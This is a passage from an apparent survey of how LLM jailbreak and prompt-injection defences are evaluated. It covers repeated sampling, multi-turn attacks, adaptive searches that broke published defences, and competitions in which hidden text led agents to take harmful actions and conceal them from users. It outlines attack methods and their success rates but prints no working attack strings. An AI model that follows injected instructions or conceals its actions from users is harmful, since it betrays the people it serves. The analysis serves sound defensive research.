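| Qwen3-0.6B, one | 28, 31, 35 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, two | 53, 56, 61 | 92 | 88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three | 61, 64, 75 | 96 | 93 |

In all six cases, the union of broken requests was slightly smaller than independent chance would produce. So the different sets breaking different requests is not by itself evidence that they complement each other, because three runs of the same set would also break different requests by chance.

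The sets may still be complementary, since three runs of one set would also fall below the independent figure, perhaps by more than the three sets did. Without those repeated runs as a control, the data cannot distinguish the effect of complementary instructions from the effect of making three attempts.

Bijection learning, the other attack in the study, shows why results for individual settings are useful. It gives the model examples of a code that replaces letters with other symbols, then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues varied the number of letters the code leaves unchanged and the number of examples, and tried 36 combinations. On Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of the 100 requests and the average was 16%, but the attack succeeded on every request under at least one combination. The VSM was 0.80.

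The best combination leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it does not encode the request. Six of the 36 combinations do this, and together they succeeded on 95 requests. None of the 30 that changed letters exceeded a 28% success rate, and together they added only five more requests. The code contributed more on Llama 3.1 8B, where the uncoded combinations succeeded on 31 requests and the coded ones added 12. In both cases the attacker made 36 attempts, so the obvious control would be to send the plain request 36 times.

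### One response and many

An evaluation that samples one response per prompt, or even a few, can easily miss a request that occasionally succeeds. Broadwater tested four models in the usual way, with three responses per prompt at temperature zero, and saw no failures in 82% of prompt-model pairs. If responses vary independently, three safe responses rule out only failure rates above 63% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 3% takes 100 safe responses.

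Broadwater collected up to 100 responses per prompt and found that some models with similar benchmark scores differed by as much as a factor of two in how often they failed. The study also reports that estimated failure rates rose as the number of responses grew. This is puzzling, because more responses should make an average rate more precise without raising it, whereas the share of prompts with at least one failure should rise. Broadwater also measured a failure rate of 5.5% on a small Gemma model at temperature zero. This does not prove that the model behaved inconsistently, since a few prompts that always fail would produce the same average.

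Larsen asked how many responses an evaluator needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label among five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends more responses at higher temperatures, with three to five bringing agreement above about 95%. That target is sensible for describing how a model usually behaves but too lenient when an attacker needs only one good answer, because the most common label for a model that complies twice in five tries is still "refusal".

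Differences in the number of responses can also make one attack look far better than another. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as temperature. On Llama 2 13B they reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack was scored on the best of 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings, while GCG was scored on one response, to the last suffix its search produced. They suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from earlier in its 500-step search.

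They then reran the experiment to see whether the token settings themselves mattered, collecting 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others that had almost no chance a small one, which is often enough over 49 attempts. The high success rate therefore required both varied responses and many attempts.

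Unmodified requests are a demanding baseline when they are sampled repeatedly. A large comparison of 17 jailbreaks tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but tried each unmodified request only once, and reported a success rate of 0.31 for the unmodified requests on Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 0.88, and many of the others below 0.6.

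The 0.83 is a poor measure of danger. The requests include political questions that no policy forbids, so a model can "fail" on some of them by giving an innocent answer. The judge also differs from the one used in the original comparison, and text generated at a temperature of 2.0 is often incoherent. Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe replies for 39% of requests.

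*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) reports on an attack that repeatedly sends unchanged requests at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. The measured success rate was 100% with a check for refusal phrases, 50% with the language model Qwen3 as the judge, and about 42% in an informal manual review. More than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase check were therefore probably false positives. Even so, 42% is a high rate for an attack that only repeats a request, without raising the temperature to an unusual level.

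The same study found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. It leaves open how much of the gain from repeated sampling comes from harmful answers that the model usually suppresses, and how much comes from garbled replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Researchers who report a jailbreak's best result over many attempts can control for both by testing the unmodified request with the same number of attempts, temperature and judge. If the jailbreak does no better, its prompt has added nothing beyond the effect of repeated attempts.

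## Tests that stop after one message

Evaluators who vary the wording and sample many replies still usually send each message in a new conversation. Chat services let users write back, and a model that refuses the first message may comply with the fifth. Multi-turn tests include these follow-up messages, with each message and its reply counting as one turn. Reported attack success rates are often much higher in multi-turn tests than in single-message tests, but some of the difference may come from the extra tries, since someone who sends five messages has five chances to succeed.

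### What a conversation adds

Chat models do not remember earlier messages, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. The reply r at turn t therefore depends on the new message q and on the history H of everything before it:

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}).

The conversation history matters because the model reads it along with the harmful request. A model that has already accepted a premise or written some of the background may be less likely to refuse the next step. An attacker can also spread a goal over several messages that each look harmless, which can defeat a safety check applied to one message at a time.

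Replies also give the attacker feedback. A refusal can reveal which part of a request triggered it, and the attacker can then rephrase that part. An attacker can have feedback without conversation history, or the reverse, because feedback changes what the attacker knows and history changes the model's input.

### Expert attackers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration. It tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, at a time when automated single-message attacks reportedly had success rates close to zero against new defences. Experienced red teamers tried to get answers to 240 HarmBench requests through an ordinary chat window, and each person had up to 30 minutes per request. A second person started afresh if the first got only a partial answer, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.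 GPT-4o also had to confirm every success.

On the three defences with public code, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, which counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. On CYGNET, a closed defence, the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they could not rerun those attacks. They published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 messages, as a data set called MHJ, including some from a separate test on biosecurity questions.

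The automated side already used six different attacks, so trying more variants cannot easily explain the gap. But the two sides differed in much more than the number of turns. The attackers on one side were people rather than programs, and they could send as many messages as they liked in half an hour and choose among three temperatures. The experts used more than one message in 91.62% of their successful HarmBench attacks, but this does not show that they needed to. The study lacks a control that restricts red teamers to one message, which Li, Han and colleagues suggest for future work. Whatever the cause of the gap, anyone who had relied on the automated tests would have badly overestimated these defences.

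### Ten thousand scripted conversations

Expert red teamers are expensive, so in *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write the attacker's side of the conversation. They tested these conversations on several models and used the ones that often worked to train the next round of attacker models. The benchmark has 10,389 conversations of two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The messages are fixed in advance, so *MultiBreak* tests the effect of conversation history but not of adapting the attack to the model's replies.

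When Song and colleagues ran each MultiBreak conversation once on GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% were successful with Llama Guard as the judge and 80.4% with GPT-4o-mini. The MHJ conversations scored 40.2% and 70.1%. MultiBreak's lead comes partly from selection, because the same two judges had helped decide which conversations to keep. When the judge was gpt-oss-safeguard, which played no part in the selection, an older collection scored slightly higher than MultiBreak on GPT-4.1-mini, 60.4% to 59.3%.

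The judges' results also differed far more on some models than on others. On a small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's success rate was 83.3% according to one of the original judges and 26.6% according to the other. When people checked a sample of the replies, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge only 13% of the time. But Llama Guard flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

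Song and colleagues report that multi-turn attacks outperform single-message attacks, and that the gap widens as the number of turns grows. However, different programs wrote the two kinds of attack, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of writing quality. The largest gain, 44.8 points, comes from the five categories of harm in which single messages had done worst. Choosing categories this way exaggerates the gain, since single messages probably did badly in some of them by chance.

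Newer models vary widely in how well they resist multi-turn attacks. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran X-Teaming, an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies, for up to five turns on 159 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 80.5% of the requests against Llama 3.3 70B, 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

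Researchers usually publish a multi-turn attack with its own budget and judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five such attacks on the same 159 requests under common rules. The original budgets allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, while the limited budget allowed ten, with at most three retries of any message and no restarts. The researchers also rescored the attacks, counting a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.

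| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Under its original rules, Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo, but with both controls in place it does worse. Crescendo then moves from last place to second on one model and comes first on the other three models tested.

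The limited budget hurt the attacks that do the most searching. Chain of Attack backs up and tries again when a conversation stalls, while X-Teaming and ActorBreaker can start over with a new approach. These three lost 20 to 35 points on GPT-5, while Crescendo, which gradually steers the conversation towards its goal, lost none.

The smaller budget reduced Foot-in-the-Door's success rate only slightly, but about five in six of its reported successes disappeared when three judges had to agree. Like repeated sampling, long attacks give a lenient judge many chances to make a mistake. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates a defence with seven multi-turn tests, counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any turn.

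Requiring three judges to agree is probably too strict, because one judge's mistake is enough to reject a real success. It also penalises Chain of Attack for stopping early, since the attack ends once its own judge marks an answer as a success and makes no further attempt to produce one that the other two would accept. Its real success rate on GPT-5 with the original budget therefore probably lies between 20.8% and 81.1%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

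These controls show how much of a published rate can come from search and lenient judging, but not how much comes from conversation, because all five attacks use conversation and no single-message attack was tested under the same rules. Crescendo's steady results suggest that it gains little from a budget above ten exchanges, but a budget of ten still gives it up to ten chances to succeed.

Some multi-turn attacks hardly use their later turns. *PsychJail* (2026) tested an attack that allowed up to five turns against four models. For each model, successful attacks took a median of one turn and a mean of between 1.20 and 1.37. An evaluator who compared the attack's five-turn success rate with that of a different, single-message attack would credit the extra turns with successes that mostly came on the first turn.

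### Conversations rewritten as one message

A more direct way to test whether an attack needs a conversation is to combine the attacker's messages into one. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) did this for each of the 537 MHJ conversations, using three fixed formats, and compared the results with those from sending the original messages one at a time to the same model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

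| Model | Original conversation | Each format alone | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4, 68.2, 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1, 62.6, 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8, 87.5, 86.8 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 83.2, 87.3, 88.6 | 95.5 |

In the last column, which Ha and colleagues emphasise, single messages beat conversations by up to 17.5 points, but the single-message attacker had three attempts and the conversation only one. Individually, the formats did better than the conversation in six of twelve cases and worse in six, with an average gain of about two points. They also produced fewer replies with the maximum harmfulness score in ten of the twelve cases. So rewriting usually preserved an attack's success but did not reliably increase it.

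The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. The judge saw only the last reply of each original conversation, whereas the reply to a rewritten attack answered every message at once and gave the judge more to flag. Red teamers had also written the original messages in response to a different model's replies and could not adjust them here. However, some tactics, such as telling a model to carry on after it has refused, seemed to depend on separate turns.

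Wei and colleagues took successful attacks, dropped the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged to the model in a new conversation. On average, about the last half of the messages was enough to get the same result. For two-turn attacks, the average shares they report imply that the final message alone worked in 54% of X-Teaming cases and 64% of cases for another attack, TROJail. Five-turn X-Teaming attacks needed between two and three messages on average.

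These averages may be somewhat too low. Wei and colleagues tested several shortened versions of each attack and recorded the shortest one that worked, so a lucky reply could make the earlier turns look less necessary than they were. They also point out that the early turns may have helped the attacker discover the later messages, even if the attack now works without those turns.

### When the history matters

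The opposite test keeps the final message and changes what comes before it. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3 8B using their own attack. Shuffling or shortening the earlier scenes of the dialogue, or inserting a refusal, made the model less likely to comply with the same final message. The attacker gained no extra attempts at that message, so the history itself must have had an effect.

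When Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the conversation history, so that the model saw each message alone, the attack lost only about a quarter of its success. Their attack also writes the accumulated history into each new prompt, replacing any refusals with harmless text. An attacker could therefore supply such a history in one message, without first having the conversation.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) kept the attacker's text the same and changed only whether it was sent whole or in pieces. Across eight models, the success rate was 21.0% for whole prompts and 24.1% for split ones. This small average difference hides larger differences between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8.3% only when whole, while on GPT-3.5 no attack worked only when split.

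Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each format, and even two runs in the same format would have disagreed on some prompts. The Claude 3 Opus percentages are consistent with just twelve successful attacks, of which five worked only when split across several messages and one worked only in a single message. If those counts are right and the formats were equally effective, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 22% of the time. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence of a difference between formats than they appear.

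A large effect can also be confined to one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorized payments. At the three middle difficulty levels, forged-receipt attacks succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn trials. For other techniques, the number of turns made almost no difference. An overall average would have made multi-turn conversation look helpful to attackers in general, even though nearly all the gain came from one group of similar attacks.

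### Separating conversation from extra attempts

Researchers who say that multi-turn attacks are more dangerous could mean that an attack needs a conversation to work, that a conversation helps the attacker find an attack that works, or that a conversation just gives the attacker more attempts.

The evidence suggests that attacks don't generally need a conversation. When Ha and colleagues rewrote successful conversations as single messages, most still worked, though a few tactics, such as forging receipts in payment tests, do seem to need one. However, all the rewritten attacks had first succeeded as conversations, so the result does not show that an attacker could have found the single-message versions without having those conversations first.

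Better evidence supports the idea that conversation helps attackers find what works, mainly through feedback. *D-Judge* (2026) tests a defence that rewords a model's replies, without changing their meaning, to mislead the program that scores them for the attacker. The defence made X-Teaming succeed less often against GPT-4o, even when it reworded only the first reply. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write each message after seeing the last reply, took the top two places on all four models once budgets and judges were equal. The attacks differ in other ways too, so this result is only suggestive.

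Extra attempts clearly account for much of the success of attacks such as Chain of Attack. They cannot fully explain every attack, because changing only the conversation history changed the response to the same final message. But nobody has measured how much of the usual multi-turn advantage would remain if a single-message attacker had the same number of attempts.

An experiment to measure this would give the same attacker the same requests under four conditions.

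| | Model sees the earlier turns | Model sees each message alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sees the replies** | Ordinary conversation | Rewriting after each reply |
| **Attacker does not see the replies** | Conversation written in advance | Independent attempts |

Every condition would use the same number of messages to the model, and the same judge would score every reply. Comparing the columns would measure the effect of history, and comparing the rows would measure the effect of feedback. The bottom right cell would show what attempts achieve without history or feedback.

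*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to comparing the two cells in the top row. It gives multi-turn attacks five turns and PAIR, the rewriting attack, five queries, with the earlier queries hidden from the target model. But PAIR and the multi-turn attacks also write their messages differently, which could account for a difference in success.

A follow-up could then test whether the successful conversations still work as single messages. The researchers would replay each conversation several times in both forms and have the judge score the same part of the answer. If the two forms worked equally often, evaluators could use conversations to find attacks and then rerun them as single messages, using less compute.

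## Tests that reuse known attacks

An evaluator can vary the position, wording and number of turns of an attack and still use only attacks that were public before anyone built the defence under test. A defence here means anything a developer adds to make attacks fail, such as extra training, an instruction in the prompt or a separate filter. Developers can read the published attacks while they build a defence, and many then test it on those same attacks.

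A generic automated attack falls between a static attack set and an adaptive attack, which the attacker tunes to the particular defence. It produces new text for each target, but uses a method designed for other systems. If an evaluator runs GCG with its default settings against a model with a new filter, the search produces new suffixes but does not optimise them to get past the filter.

Some researchers define an "adaptive" attack more strictly than others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) applies the term to any procedure that gets feedback from the deployed defence and revises the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also require the attacker to tailor the attack to the defence's particular design and spend considerable resources doing so.

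### Who moves last

Write ASR(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. A developer who already has the list of attacks can choose the d that does best against them. After release the order reverses, because attackers can probe the finished defence before they choose a. Moving first never helps the developer:

min over d of [max over a of ASR(a, d)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of ASR(a, d)].

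On the left, the developer commits to a defence and the attacker picks the best attack against it, while on the right, the developer responds to a known attack. Suppose there are only two attacks and two filters, and each filter stops one attack and misses the other. If the developer sees the attack first, they pick the matching filter and the ASR is 0%, but if the attacker sees the filter first, they pick the other attack and the ASR is 100%. The gap is usually smaller because real defences stop some attacks their developers never saw, but a static test can't measure the gap.

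Tests of patches have the same problem. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed one vulnerability, but weak evidence about the next technique, because Anthropic already knew this one when it added the classifier.

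### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Three of these change the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a filter, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

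They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, search-based methods and human red teaming. For each defence they chose whichever they expected to work best. They also checked apparent successes by hand, since an automated search can find attacks that fool the judge instead of the model.

Two of the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep an AI agent focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, the built-in static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested.

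Spotlighting contributed little to the 1% result, which was measured on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time with no added defense. Static results on other models are quite different. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
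|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The static attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who tested a new defence on this model with the static attack would have reported complete success, even if the defence did nothing.

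Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the results for three of the models, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference the static test did not detect. They expect that a larger budget would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini, and the search's results vary a good deal from run to run, so Spotlighting may only have slowed the attack.

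They also write that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. In the Gemini results, however, PIGuard and MELON were the only two defences at 0% on the static attack, and they also held up best under search. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Adaptation or more attempts

The search could try up to 800 pieces of attack text in each scenario, while the static figure comes from one fixed template, so extra attempts may explain part of the gap. For Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, the static rate was 1% and the search rate was 99%. If every scenario had the same 1% chance of breaking on each try, 69 tries with the template would break half of them and 800 would break nearly all. The search needed a median of 37 tries. More likely, the template fails every time in most scenarios, and repeating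 it would gain little. Repeating the template 800 times would show how much of the gap comes from extra attempts, but Nasr and colleagues do not report that control.

One of their results does isolate the value of knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached 76% without knowledge of this check and 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. Most of the attack's success therefore came from feedback and repeated tries, and knowing the design and code added 19 points.

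Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's report on the new model's abilities and safety tests, provides a better-controlled comparison. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged on the newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended thinking on and without special safeguards against prompt injection.

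| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3 | 56.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7 | 86.9 |

Both attackers made the same number of attempts against the target, so extra attempts can't explain these increases. Gray Swan did the additional work beforehand, in training.

The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and much less safe against the second. Some of that change came from the set-up, because a cybersecurity classifier passed many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer. Sonnet 5 is the clearest case because the first test passed none of its requests to another model, and its rate still rose from 0.3% to 19.5%.

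In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Three months later, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 87% of its attempts on Fable 5. The two results don't conflict, because the tests used different scenarios as well as different attacks. But a customer who had read only the June result would have had little reason to expect the later one.

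### Five hundred human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections by hand and could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers did not tell them whether a defence was running, or which one. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

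At least one person broke each of 29 scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. The human result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it partly reflects the best-of-K effect. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person therefore had only a small lead over the program, and most of the human advantage came from the group's size and variety.

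The organisers ran each task with and without the defence. In 17 of 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence in place. The defences probably did not help attackers that often. Different people attempted the two versions, with different amounts of effort, and these differences may have affected the success rate more than the defence did. MELON was the exception, with a lower success rate on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, it cut the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%.

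### The precedent in computer vision

Researchers on image classifiers learned this lesson years earlier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. Those seven defences mainly made gradients useless to the standard search. They left the classifier's mistakes in place, and a modified search found them. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences. This result is the most awkward for evaluators because the developers had already tried to test those defences with adaptive attacks, so a test described as adaptive may still miss the weak point.

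Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, suggest why the lesson did not carry over to language models. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks by hand. Image classifiers were unusual in that a program such as PGD could beat any human with little compute, so researchers came to see a strong evaluation as a matter of running the right program. They built similar programs for language models, but text is much harder to search than pixels. GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce one 20-token suffix, and skilled people still routinely do better.

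Evaluators with limited money could then either reuse published attack strings or run a generic attack on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider the resulting evaluations worse than those of image classifiers a decade ago.

The vision research also gives some reason for optimism. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed against attackers who adapted, but adversarial training, which searches for a new attack at every step, gave real robustness to the kind of attack it searched for. So a developer can repeatedly find new attacks and train the model against them, if the search is good enough.

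### Objections to adaptive testing

Critics can object that these attackers have unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computation on purpose, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Anthropic calls the threat model in its own Shade tests "deliberately permissive", since real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection with every attempt. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had access to the filters' confidence scores, which a deployed product need not reveal.

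The objection has some force for prompt injection against a stranger's agent. It is weaker for jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and can query the deployment directly. The query budgets were also not enormous, with successful searches against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro taking a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. An attacker could run those queries on their own account and send the victim only the finished text, although the real agent's tools and instructions might differ enough to make the attack fail.

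The complaint that adaptive results are difficult to reproduce or compare is harder to answer. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the defences, because they used different benchmarks and attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, and found adaptive success rates of at most 50%, where Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% to 96%. Its adaptive attacks ran on only 40 selected cases per model, because running all of them would have cost too much. Both sets of figures are valid lower bounds on what an attacker can do, and a weaker attacker produces a lower bound.

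Evaluators can reproduce a successful attack by saving its text and sending it again, even if they can't reproduce the search that found it. An adaptive test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the testers may just have been tired or unimaginative. Readers therefore need to know who attacked, for how long and with what information.

The 12 results also do not mean that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The drawback of these systems is that they can handle only some tasks.

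The best argument for static sets is that they catch regressions, where an update lets an old attack work again. They also take few resources to run and give the same test each time. Many attackers copy what is already online, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against these attackers. But a low ASR shows only that the system resists the attacks in the set. Evaluators could sensibly run the static set on every version and save the adaptive tests for versions that pass.

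### What developers disclose

In its card for Fable 5.1, the model before the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false reassurance. Its prompt injection tests range from nearly static to adaptive. The last two columns give the attack successes against Fable 5.1.

| Test | Where the attacks came from | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With them |
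|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Public competitions against other models | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, first Shade attacker | Training on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Longer training on the same scenarios | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | Optimisation on the test scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
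| Browser use | Testing on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Gray Swan built the benchmark in the first row with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. It contains 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models do worse on the benchmark than models that took no part. Anthropic therefore leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. The remaining scores are fairer to compare, but they all measure attacks written for other models. The browser result has the same limitation, since its zero comes from attacks that testers developed on Opus 4.7 and then reused.

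Anthropic tests for jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks with an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times, is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 against this attacker. Two outside firms also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Because the card reports these budgets, readers can see that Trajectory Labs' 74 hours is about two working weeks for one person, far less than a determined group could spend.

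When VentureBeat compared three developers early in 2026, only Anthropic had published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts, and only Anthropic gave results with safeguards on and off. OpenAI reported more than 400 external testers, but that number doesn't show how many attempts they made or whether they tuned their attacks to the safeguards. Promptfoo, an independent tester, found that jailbreak success against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn tests. OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figure, though its later cards may differ.

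## Tests of the model without the system around it

Jailbreak tests, including adaptive ones, usually assume that the attacker is the user, that the attack arrives through the chat box and that the target is a single model. These assumptions covered most of the risk when the product was little more than a chat window. Companies now also sell agents, which use a model to read email and web pages, run commands and save notes for later sessions, and an attacker can exploit any of these abilities. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) cites surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which covered the model but not how people deploy it.

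They distinguish three possible targets of a test. A model is a trained neural network. A product is an application built on it, such as an assistant for financial analysis. A system is the product together with its surroundings, including monitoring software, staff and users. The imagined evaluator with her 100 requests tested only the model.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to chat with the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models, either by chatting with an agent or by hiding text in data that it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Hidden text also did better in the other two categories of harm where participants used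 both routes. These are rates per session, so running more sessions would not raise them. But participants chose their own targets, and the scenarios that allowed hidden text may have been easier.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on hidden text. Each agent had a harmless task, and the attacker could fill one slot in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

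The success rate, here a share of attempts, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They made about 12,000 attempts against it, or over 300 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken the model in about 80% of the scenarios. Its failures were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, and a company would need to know whether its product resembles one of them.

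Requiring concealment also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the concealment conditions in only about half of those. For a thief who doesn't care whether the victim notices afterwards, 16% is the more relevant figure.

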